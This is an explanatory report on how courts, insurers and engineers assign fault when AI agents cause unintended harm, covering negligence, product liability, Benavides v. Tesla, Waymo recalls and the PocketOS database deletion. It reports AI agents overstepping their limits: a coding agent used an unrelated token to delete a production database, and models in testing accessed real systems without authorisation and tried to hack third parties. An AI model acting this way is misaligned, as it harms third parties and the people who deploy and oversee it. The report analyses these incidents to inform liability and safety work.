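# Attributing fault when an AI agent causes harm that no one intended

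## What intent, negligence, defect and misalignment mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser, with little human direction. Agents write software, maintain servers and deal with customers, and they sometimes harm people who had no part in deploying them. Attributing fault for such harm means deciding which person or company, if any, should be held responsible, and on what grounds. This is difficult when nobody intended the harm and nobody can confidently explain why the agent acted as it did.

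In a hypothetical case, a web-hosting firm tells an agent to fix a server that keeps running out of disk space. The agent deletes a large folder and reports that the problem is fixed. The folder held ten years of work by a photographer who rented space on the same storage system and had never dealt with the firm. Months earlier, an employee of the firm had given the agent administrator rights and forgotten to revoke them. Another company, the developer, had trained the model behind the agent and sold access to it. The hosting firm is the deployer because it put the agent to work and granted it access.

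A court, an insurer and a safety engineer might all ask for "the cause" of the deletion, but they would accept different answers. The court would want to know what the developer and the deployer each did, and whether the photographer can recover her loss from either. The insurer would ask whether the deployer's policy covers the deletion, which may depend on whether it counts as an accident, a professional error or something the policy excludes. The safety engineer would check the logs to find out what produced the deletion and whether it would happen again.

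### Intent, recklessness and negligence

The court's questions belong mostly to tort, the part of private law that makes one person compensate another for a wrongful injury even if they have no contract. Part of tort law depends on the defendant's state of mind. Intent is the hardest state of mind to prove, and its legal meaning is wider than its everyday one. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, recognises two forms of intent in a passage reprinted by CALI, a publisher of free legal textbooks. A person intends a consequence if they act in order to produce it, or if they act knowing that it is "substantially certain to result". A hosting firm that ordered the agent to wipe the photographer's folder would intend its deletion in the first sense. A firm that ordered the agent to wipe the whole shared drive, knowing that other people's folders were on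 it, would intend the deletion of those folders in the second sense, even if it didn't care about them.

American law generally treats knowledge of harm as intent only when someone is nearly certain that a particular person or small group will be harmed. A developer with a million customers may be almost certain that its agent will delete somebody's files this year, but that generally isn't enough to establish intent. If it were, every car maker would be considered to intend the crashes of its cars.

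Recklessness lies between intent and negligence. The Restatement defines it as conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm, but Rapp writes in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have been unable to interpret the definition's key elements consistently. A manager would fairly clearly be reckless if they watched the agent delete two wrong folders on Monday and left it running unsupervised, with full permissions, on Tuesday.

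Negligence requires no such awareness. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) lists its elements in a summary of a legal statement on AI harms, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of judges, barristers and academics. The defendant must owe the claimant a duty of care, fall short of the required standard, and cause foreseeable harm by doing so. In the photographer's case, the hosting firm had a duty to take care of strangers' data that its agent could reach. The breach might be the forgotten administrator rights. She must also have suffered damage of a kind the law compensates, so she would have little to claim if a technician restored every file from a backup within the hour.

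Causation begins with the "but for" test, which Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, describe as common to legal systems generally. Under this test, the breach is a cause of her loss if she would still have her files without it. She would, because the agent could not have touched them if the rights had been withdrawn. But the model's choice of folder, the decision to use an agent at all, and the storage company's decision to put two customers on one drive also pass the test. Every legal system that Erdélyi and Erdélyi compare therefore narrows the list of causes through further judgments, mainly about foreseeability. English courts can also loosen the test. Whittaker notes that they may ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage when nobody can show that its conduct alone made the difference.

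### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 two men working from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the lines that held a row of barges to a pier. The row broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left twenty-one hours before. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, which would reduce the damages it could recover.

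Hand made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

He applied it without figures. He observed that barges were constantly moving in and out of a crowded wartime harbour, held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The Restatement, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists much the same factors in words: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions.

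With figures the reasoning runs as follows. Suppose the hosting firm could have spent $20,000 on a check that stops the agent and asks a person to confirm any deletion outside the folder named in its task. Without the check, the chance of a $5 million loss is 1%, an expected loss of $50,000. With it, the chance is 0.2%, an expected loss of $10,000. The check saves

(0.01 − 0.002) × $5,000,000 = $40,000

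and costs $20,000, so omitting it is negligent. What counts is the part of the risk that the precaution removes. At these prices a check that lowered the chance by less than 0.4 percentage points would not be worth buying, and a firm could reasonably go without it.

P, the chance of the loss, is the weak point in this calculation. If it had been 0.3% without the check, and the check still removed four-fifths of it, the saving would be $12,000 and omitting the check would be reasonable. Opposing lawyers can agree on the price of the check and the value of the files but reach opposite results because they disagree about how often an agent deletes the wrong thing. The developer's pre-release test results and what the deployer had seen of the agent's behaviour therefore carry great weight.

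The formula can also go wrong when every number is known. Perry (2024) imagines a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 in expected harm. The usual test makes it negligent not to slow down. But the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and delaying them costs the public care worth $480. Slowing down therefore costs $530 in total, and the threat of liability leads the driver to take a precaution that leaves society worse off. The hosting firm's check could have the same fault. If waiting for human confirmation delayed repairs worth $25,000 to other customers, the full cost of the check would rise from $20,000 to $45,000, which is more than the $40,000 it would save. The usual test would still call it negligent to omit the check.

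### Defects and strict liability

The photographer may have a claim under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness or intent. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that strict liability typically applies to a particular source of danger, while negligence applies to conduct. Explosives are the standard example of such a danger. Economists dispute whether strict liability gives companies better reasons to take care than negligence does. For most consumers, the important form is product liability, under which a maker is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product.

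American law divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle from a batch. A design defect is present in every unit because the design is less safe than the law requires. Courts test for it by asking what consumers expect or by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they could have avoided had they known. Liability for design and warning defects is called strict, but it is often less strict in practice, because weighing risks against benefits is much like what courts do in a negligence case.

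Agents fit this scheme awkwardly. A harmful tendency resembles a design defect because every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training sets, but no one designed the tendency. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concedes that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects does not map neatly onto AI, and argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. On that view, the photographer's lawyer would compare the model to a car built from bad steel. The warning claim is the easiest to picture. It would allege that the developer knew the agent sometimes deletes files outside its task and left that out of the documentation.

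She would first have to show that the agent is a product. Whittaker reports that in England the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI only when it is part of physical goods such as robots, and that a purely software system is unlikely to qualify.

### What an engineer means by misalignment

Safety engineers classify the same event by what failed in the system. An operational failure is a mistake in the set-up around a model, such as the administrator rights that nobody withdrew. A capability failure occurs when the model tries to do the right thing but can't. Perhaps the agent misread a file path and mistook the photographer's folder for temporary data. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue ends, or use means, that its developer or user did not want. The agent would show misalignment if it had read the owner's name on the folder and deleted it anyway because that freed the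 most space. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a related distinction between what models can do and whether they will misbehave when they get the chance, and describes the tendency to misbehave as significantly harder to test.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The paper calls it a mistake when the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line, unaware that the line needed maintenance.

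Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" much more broadly than lawyers do. As they explain in a footnote, it covers a model that acts on a bias it has learned as a kind of instinct, and a model whose training led it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. If an engineer used the word this way and reported that an agent knowingly deleted the files, a judge could easily take it to mean the knowledge that makes a tort intentional.

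Lawyers and technologists often misunderstand each other's terms in this way. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes technologists who did not realise that "harm" is a specific and consequential concept in law, and lawyers who misunderstood the engineers' term for the first phase of training. "Recklessness" could now be misunderstood in the same way. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, uses it for a pattern in a model's behaviour, the propensity to keep trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm, whereas in law it means that a person was aware of a risk and disregarded it.

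Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* discusses four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The company at first described three of them as closer to operational failures, and later judged that the models' conduct was also misaligned. The two diagnoses are compatible because each passes the "but for" test. In the company's view, proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and so presumably would a model that stopped at the first good evidence that its targets were real. Shah and colleagues likewise warn that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

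The engineer's categories, then, do not translate one by one into the lawyer's. Suppose the engineer establishes that the agent which deleted the photographer's folder was misaligned. Her legal position still depends on other facts:

- If the developer had seen the agent delete files outside its task in one test run out of fifty, and released it without a fix or a warning, she may have a claim in negligence and another for a defective product.
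- If the developer tested with every method then known and the tendency never appeared, negligence is hard to prove. The product may be defective all the same.
- If the developer skipped the tests but the law does not treat software as a product, as is probably so in England, only negligence remains.
- If careful tests had found nothing and the law does not treat the software as a product, she may have no claim against the developer at all.

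Someone can be at fault even when nothing is wrong with the model. If a deployer points an agent at the wrong drive and it destroys a stranger's files, that is ordinary negligence by the deployer, even if the agent did just what a sensible user would want given the information it had.

### Three meanings of "no identifiable intent"

People who say that there was no identifiable intent behind an agent's action may mean any of three things, and the legal consequences differ.

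People who say that no one intended a harm often mean that no human wanted the result. The hosting firm, for example, wanted disk space. Tort law regularly deals with such harm, including most car crashes and botched operations. The lack of intent rules out the intentional torts in most cases, but leaves negligence and product liability unaffected. The British statement that Whittaker summarises is limited to this kind of non-deliberate harm, yet it still covers contract, negligence, professional liability, product liability and more.

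Others mean that the agent has no mind the law recognises. If a human technician had carelessly deleted the folder, the photographer could sue the employer through vicarious liability, which makes one person answer for a wrong committed by another. Whittaker explains that no one can be vicariously liable for what an AI system itself did, because AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who acted wrongfully while using the system. In 2023, Cooper and colleagues went further and described models as lacking intent altogether. Some researchers have since proposed formal definitions of intention that a program could meet, but meeting one would not make the program a legal person. Whether or not a program can have intent, the court must look for fault in people's conduct.

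The remaining meaning is that nobody may be able to establish an agent's reasons, even if they exist in some sense as whatever process inside the model led to this action and not another. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, in British government tests, models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities. The researchers said in August 2026 that they were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. A model's own account does not settle such doubts. Anthropic has conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

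Someone can be at fault even if nobody knows why the agent did what it did. The photographer has to prove that someone took too little care or supplied a defective product. She does not have to prove the agent's reasons, just as the victim of a brake failure does not have to explain the metallurgy of the brakes. The reasons still matter as evidence of carelessness or a defect. They may show that the developer could have foreseen the deletion, or that the problem was in the deployer's set-up, and they may affect how a court divides the loss between the two companies.

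### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that blaming the people behind the machine is itself unjust. The classic argument, in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternative actions. With a traditional machine, the operating manual describes how the device will behave, so an operator who follows it has control and accepts responsibility. Similarly, a householder who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

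Matthias then considers cases where people lack control. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay, the technician is not to blame, and society absorbs the loss. If the rover instead steers itself, having learned from its own experience on Mars which terrain is safe, and falls into a hole, the operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the decision rested on facts the machine gathered after landing. In another example, a learning elevator strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to his company, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias argues that nobody in such cases has enough control to be justly held responsible. He considers it unrealistic to give such machines up, so society faces a gap that traditional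 ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Unlike his machines, many agents built on language models have weights that stay fixed after release, so testing before release is more informative than it was for his elevator. The rest of the argument applies to them fairly well. A neural network contains no list of rules that a programmer could read and correct, and an agent often works where its maker cannot watch it or step in.

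The usual reply is that Matthias asks for control over the wrong thing. The hosting firm did not control the deletion, but it did control whether to use an agent, what access to give it and whether to require confirmation. The developer controlled the training, the tests and the release date. Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he allows that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling such elevators if the operating manual did not properly advertise their dangers. In another footnote, he says that knowing 97% of elevators run near their best performance does not help settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee against errors. But such knowledge is very useful for judging negligence, because Hand's formula uses the probability of harm, not a guarantee. A company that knows its agent will go wrong in 3% of runs knows enough to have a duty to take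 precautions, even if it can never predict which runs.

Legislators and lawyers have mostly accepted the reply. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the case in its analysis of a bill to rule out such defences in advance. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with one. The bill became law and, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously.

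English law tends toward the same result without a statute. According to Whittaker, developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously unless that harm was unforeseeable. The law firm Pinsent Masons infers that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, which is the opposite of Matthias's conclusion.

The phrase "unless unforeseeable" leaves a smaller gap open. The California statute, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think that some machine-learning systems behave in ways that nobody could foresee in the legal sense, and they point out that even strict liability in common-law countries requires the defendant to have been able to foresee the type of harm. How often this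 will matter depends on how broadly courts describe the type. It was perhaps unforeseeable that the agent would delete this photographer's archive while clearing a disk, but it was foreseeable that it would delete data it should not. Proof is a separate difficulty. The Law Gazette reports that the British statement predicts "liability gaps" where claimants cannot show what caused an autonomous system's decision. Herbosch answers that courts have long coped with similar uncertainty in medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

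American doctrine is still taking shape. In October 2024 the American Law Institute began work on its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to derive rules for AI from existing tort law. The project was still at the draft stage in June 2026. For losses that liability rules don't cover, Matthias mentions the old remedies of taxation and insurance, which spread the cost of blameless accidents over many people. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose guarantee schemes, funded at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate victims whose lawsuits have little or no chance of success.

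## A Tesla crash judged as a product defect

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in the Florida Keys that no one had intended. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to prove that the car's design or warnings were defective and that the defect had contributed to the crash. They did not have to prove that a part had broken or that Tesla had been careless. The jury found that a defect had contributed, but it put most of the blame on the driver.

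### The crash on Card Sound Road

Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. Autopilot combined automatic steering with a cruise control that adjusted to traffic, and the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout. The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

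The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm for any of them. McGee later told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." The car ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In three months, Autopilot had given McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

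Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Only the design and warning claims went to trial, Claims Journal (2025) reported. Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a defect need only be a substantial cause, not the main one. She accepted that a jury could find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent and that a better design would probably have kept his attention on the road.

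This was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and that drivers without Autopilot had run the same stop sign. Bloom held that the plaintiffs could reach a jury without ruling out that possibility.

### How $129 million became $42.57 million

The jury put the plaintiffs' total loss at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Under comparative fault, the rule that divides a loss among those who contributed to it, Tesla owes only its own share:

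0.33 × $129,000,000 = $42,570,000.

The other $86.43 million is McGee's share, which the plaintiffs cannot collect from Tesla. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing the judgment against Tesla to about $243 million. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the verdict as $329 million, which matches the punitive damages plus the whole loss, including McGee's share. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

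The jurors had no formula for dividing fault 67 to 33. They had to compare how badly McGee drove with the condition of Tesla's product, and express both as percentages of the same total.

Punitive damages make the defendant's state of mind relevant again. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group supporting Tesla, argues that the company's compliance with industry standards, its efforts to reduce misuse and the driver's larger share of the blame each rule out such damages. It also argues that the award exceeds Florida's usual cap of three times compensatory damages, which is $127.71 million if based on Tesla's share. The plaintiffs say the cap should be based on the whole $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million and leave the award intact. If the foundation is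 right about the cap, the finding against McGee saves Tesla a further $72 million.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has filed a brief on Tesla's side. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

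### What an ordinary consumer expects

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff may rely on either or both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. A carmaker can foresee that drivers will look away from the road, so the test still applied even though McGee was careless.

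The plaintiffs argued that Tesla itself had created the expectation that Autopilot would protect careless drivers. One Tesla commercial described the person in the driver's seat as there "only for legal reasons". Tesla had also found in its own surveys that a significant number of consumers thought the name Autopilot meant a car could drive itself. McGee knew he was responsible for the car, but he thought of the system as a copilot that would "avoid crashes".

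The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, makes the opposite case. It argues that people in 2019 knew they had to supervise such systems, and that no ordinary consumer who was steering and accelerating would have expected the car to take back control. This is a good argument about braking, but a weaker one about whether the car should have let an inattentive driver use Autopilot on that road.

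Tesla gave a similar defence to the warning claim, saying that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that drivers should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Tesla's publicity had suggested that they could. The owner's manual did repeatedly warn that the driver had to stay alert and that automatic braking would not prevent every crash. Florida law usually bars users from challenging the wording of a warning they never read, unless the maker's fault kept them from reading it. The plaintiffs said Tesla was at fault because the manual was available only in electronic form and was hard to reach.

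The consumer-expectation test is harder to apply when a system fails only occasionally and nothing in it has broken. Suppose the agent from the photographer's case deletes the wrong folder in three of every thousand clean-up jobs. Its developer will say that ordinary customers know such systems make mistakes, but a customer who expects a few wrong answers doesn't necessarily expect to lose a folder. People also haven't used agents long enough to have settled expectations about them. And because the photographer never used the agent herself, she would depend, like the couple beside the Tahoe, on what somebody else expected of the product that harmed her.

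### A reasonable alternative design

Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. This weighing is close to Hand's formula for negligence, but the plaintiff must identify a design the maker could have used.

Tesla (2025) lists the plaintiffs' proposed alternatives in its motion to set the verdict aside. Geofencing would have stopped Autopilot from running on roads such as Card Sound Road. A camera would have checked whether McGee was watching the road, whereas Tesla's system relied on his hands being on the wheel. A broader braking system would have reacted to objects outside the car's lane.

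Tesla answered that no car in 2019 had all of these features, and that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. The year matters because a Florida statute requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the maker built the product. The Chamber adds that the broader braking system would have created its own safety risk, since a car that brakes for nonexistent threats may be hit from behind.

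Of the alternatives, the braking proposal looks weakest, because it carried a real danger of its own and Tesla said that no car then on sale could do it. Geofencing looks strongest. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac's Super Cruise already kept drivers from using it outside the conditions it was designed for, and federal crash investigators had recommended such limits to Tesla and other makers in 2017. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. Geofencing would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone, so its value in this case depended on the claim that Autopilot had made him complacent.

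Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* treats the dispute as an old one about how far companies must go to make their products foolproof. Florida law doesn't require a foolproof product, and a plaintiff suing over an AI agent would have to propose an alternative that a developer could have built, not a model that never makes mistakes. She might propose a required confirmation before any deletion, or an earlier version of the model that had done better in tests.

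Software makes the comparison easier in one respect, because experts can run both designs on the same task thousands of times. The results might still not prove causation. Bloom repeats in the order the rule that a plaintiff loses on causation if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced". Suppose the agent deletes the wrong folder in 3 runs out of 1,000 and the alternative does so in 1. If the alternative adds no new failures, it prevents two-thirds of the old ones, so it would probably have saved the photographer's archive. If it fails in 2 runs instead, it prevents only a third, and the photographer would lose on those figures alone, even though the alternative is clearly safer. She would need evidence about her own case, such as a log showing that the agent made the kind of deletion that the alternative blocks.

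### Inferring a defect that nobody can name

Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, could not say why the Tesla had failed to brake. Autopilot might have suppressed the emergency brake, or the brake might have failed independently. The systems depended heavily on one another, and the plaintiffs called the relationship between them opaque.

The malfunction doctrine helps some plaintiffs in this position. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) allows a jury to infer that a product was defective when it was sold, without proof of the specific defect. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from something else. For example, if a new kettle bursts on its third use, the owner does not have to find the flaw in the metal. Florida courts have allowed a similar inference since *Cassisi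 v. Maytag* (1981), a case about a clothes dryer and a house fire. A related rule lets juries infer negligence from the mere fact that some kinds of accident happened.

McGee believed that his car had malfunctioned. Tesla maintained that the emergency brake was designed only for vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane, so it had worked as designed when it didn't brake for the side of a parked Tahoe. If Tesla is right, the complaint is about the design, and Bloom noted in the order that a plaintiff must prove a design defect with expert testimony. The plaintiffs therefore named particular defects instead of relying on an inference.

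The doctrine suits an agent even less well, because it works best for a single unit that departs from the maker's design, and copies of a model are identical. Many agents also choose their actions partly at random, so one given the same instructions twice may delete the wrong folder the first time and the right one the second. A rare mistake may therefore be part of the product's normal performance rather than a sign that this copy was faulty. The developer can also point to other possible causes, such as a vague instruction, a faulty tool or access rights that the hosting firm forgot to withdraw, though these would defeat the inference of a defect only if they fully explained the loss. The defect must also have existed when the product left the developer, and developers often change their software afterwards.

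An expert can run an agent again after it fails, which is impossible with a burst kettle. If the agent deletes the folder in 400 of 1,000 repeat runs, a jury could sensibly infer a defect. If it does so in 3, the tendency is real, but whether 3 is too many is a question for the risk-utility test, and the plaintiff again has to propose an alternative. If it never does so, that doesn't clear the developer, because a failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run would be absent from about nine in ten such batches.

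### Whether software is a product

Nobody doubted that a Model S is a product, but American courts have no settled rule on whether an agent that a company rents out over the internet is one.

The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from another federal court in Florida in May 2025. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway allowed the mother's product claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She ruled early in the case, assuming the mother's allegations were true, and no appeals court has reviewed the decision because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Bloom cited *Garcia* a month after it came out, but only for the point that a plaintiff who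 knows a product's risks may be unable to blame the product.

Courts hearing claims against social media companies have disagreed over similar questions. In 2023 a California state judge rejected strict product claims over harm to young users but allowed a negligence claim. A federal judge in the same state considered the platforms' features one by one and let several product claims continue. In July 2025 a divided New York appeals court dismissed product claims over the Buffalo supermarket shooting, largely because it saw them as complaints about content, for which federal law protects platforms. The photographer's claim would avoid much of this difficulty because she objects to a deletion, which is much easier to describe as a fault in how software works than anything a chatbot wrote.

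This uncertainty is one reason plaintiffs usually plead negligence and product defect together, because one claim can succeed even if the other fails. A defect must have existed when the product left its maker, while negligence can also cover what the company did later, such as letting McGee keep his access after 23 strikeouts. A deployer that only uses an agent has usually sold nothing, so negligence may be the only claim against it.

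The *Benavides* plaintiffs relied almost entirely on strict liability and won without bringing a claim for negligent failure to warn. But the Washington Legal Foundation now argues that, after a trial on strict liability alone, the appeals court should review especially closely an award meant to punish Tesla for its conduct.

### Cars with no driver to share the blame

McGee's share of the fault cut the compensatory damages Tesla owed by two-thirds. If the jury had found nobody else at fault, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million. A robotaxi has no driver to share the fault, and a warning to watch the road doesn't help a passenger in the back seat. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, owned every vehicle affected by a safety recall in spring 2026, according to a filing with NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator. That made Waymo both developer and deployer, as this report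 uses those terms.

That recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, where a Waymo car entered a flooded road, as the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported. It covered 3,791 driving systems whose software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to the filing, as reported by SelfDrivingCars360's *Waymo Forced to Issue Second Software Fix in a Month*, the software could fail to recognise the zone or wrongly give priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the sensors may all have worked, and the fault lay in how the software ranked dangers. NHTSA (2026) listed the faulty component as self-driving software.

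Regulators estimated that every vehicle in the June recall had the defect, although most had presumably never driven into a closed construction zone. The defect was a behavior that all the cars shared but showed only in certain conditions. In recalls for bad parts, often only some of the vehicles are expected to have one.

Neither recall depended on whether Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Federal law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and a fleet that is safer than human drivers overall can still handle floods badly. A low average crash rate would help Waymo against a claim that its cars should not be on the road at all, but much less against a claim by someone injured in a construction zone, who could propose the same car with one behaviour corrected as the alternative design.

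The recall alone would not win that person's case, because a regulator's use of the word "defect" does not decide a tort claim. Waymo began updating the construction-zone software on June 16, according to a copy of the regulator's record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Federal rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove the earlier product was defective. She could use the repair to show that it was feasible, but only if Waymo disputed that.

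## A coding agent that deleted a company's database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Four companies had a part in the deletion, whereas the Tesla jury divided fault between a driver and a carmaker. PocketOS was using the agent. Anysphere made Cursor, the coding tool that ran it. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud host, stored the data and carried out the delete command.

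### The deletion and the accounts of it

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of its system used for testing. The agent found that a credential did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk hosted by the cloud provider Railway. This required a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the production database and its backups were gone.

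The next morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken a rule against running destructive commands without being asked. Crane calls the reply a confession, but any model's account of itself is weak evidence of the cause. The command, the token and the written rules are better evidence.

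Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. He noted that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that "can stop" actions that might destroy a production environment. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to keep agents from changing anything without approval.

Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Mahmoud Abdelwahab's later account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, was less apologetic. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's programming interface (API) carried it out as it would any other. Crane had written that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.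 Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters, and it recovered all of PocketOS's data.

### What the contracts allow

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. PocketOS's most direct claim would be for breach of contract, which requires a broken promise but not carelessness. However, software companies promise little. In September 2026, Anysphere's *Terms of Service* offered Cursor "as is", excluded lost profits, and capped the company's total liability at $100 or the customer's last six months of fees, whichever was greater. If the same terms applied in April, a customer paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200.

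Another clause makes users responsible for data loss if they switch on a feature that runs code without asking them first. PocketOS's responsibility could therefore depend on whether it had switched that feature on. A company with a separately negotiated agreement would have to check that agreement instead.

California courts generally refuse to enforce such limits against claims of fraud, wilful injury or gross negligence. The limits also bind only the parties to the contract. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises a law firm's warning that such limits do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that controlled the agent in practice. The rental firms had not accepted Cursor's terms merely by using PocketOS. They could sue Anysphere in tort, or sue PocketOS, the victim in Crane's account,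 under their own contracts with it.

### Negligence and defect claims

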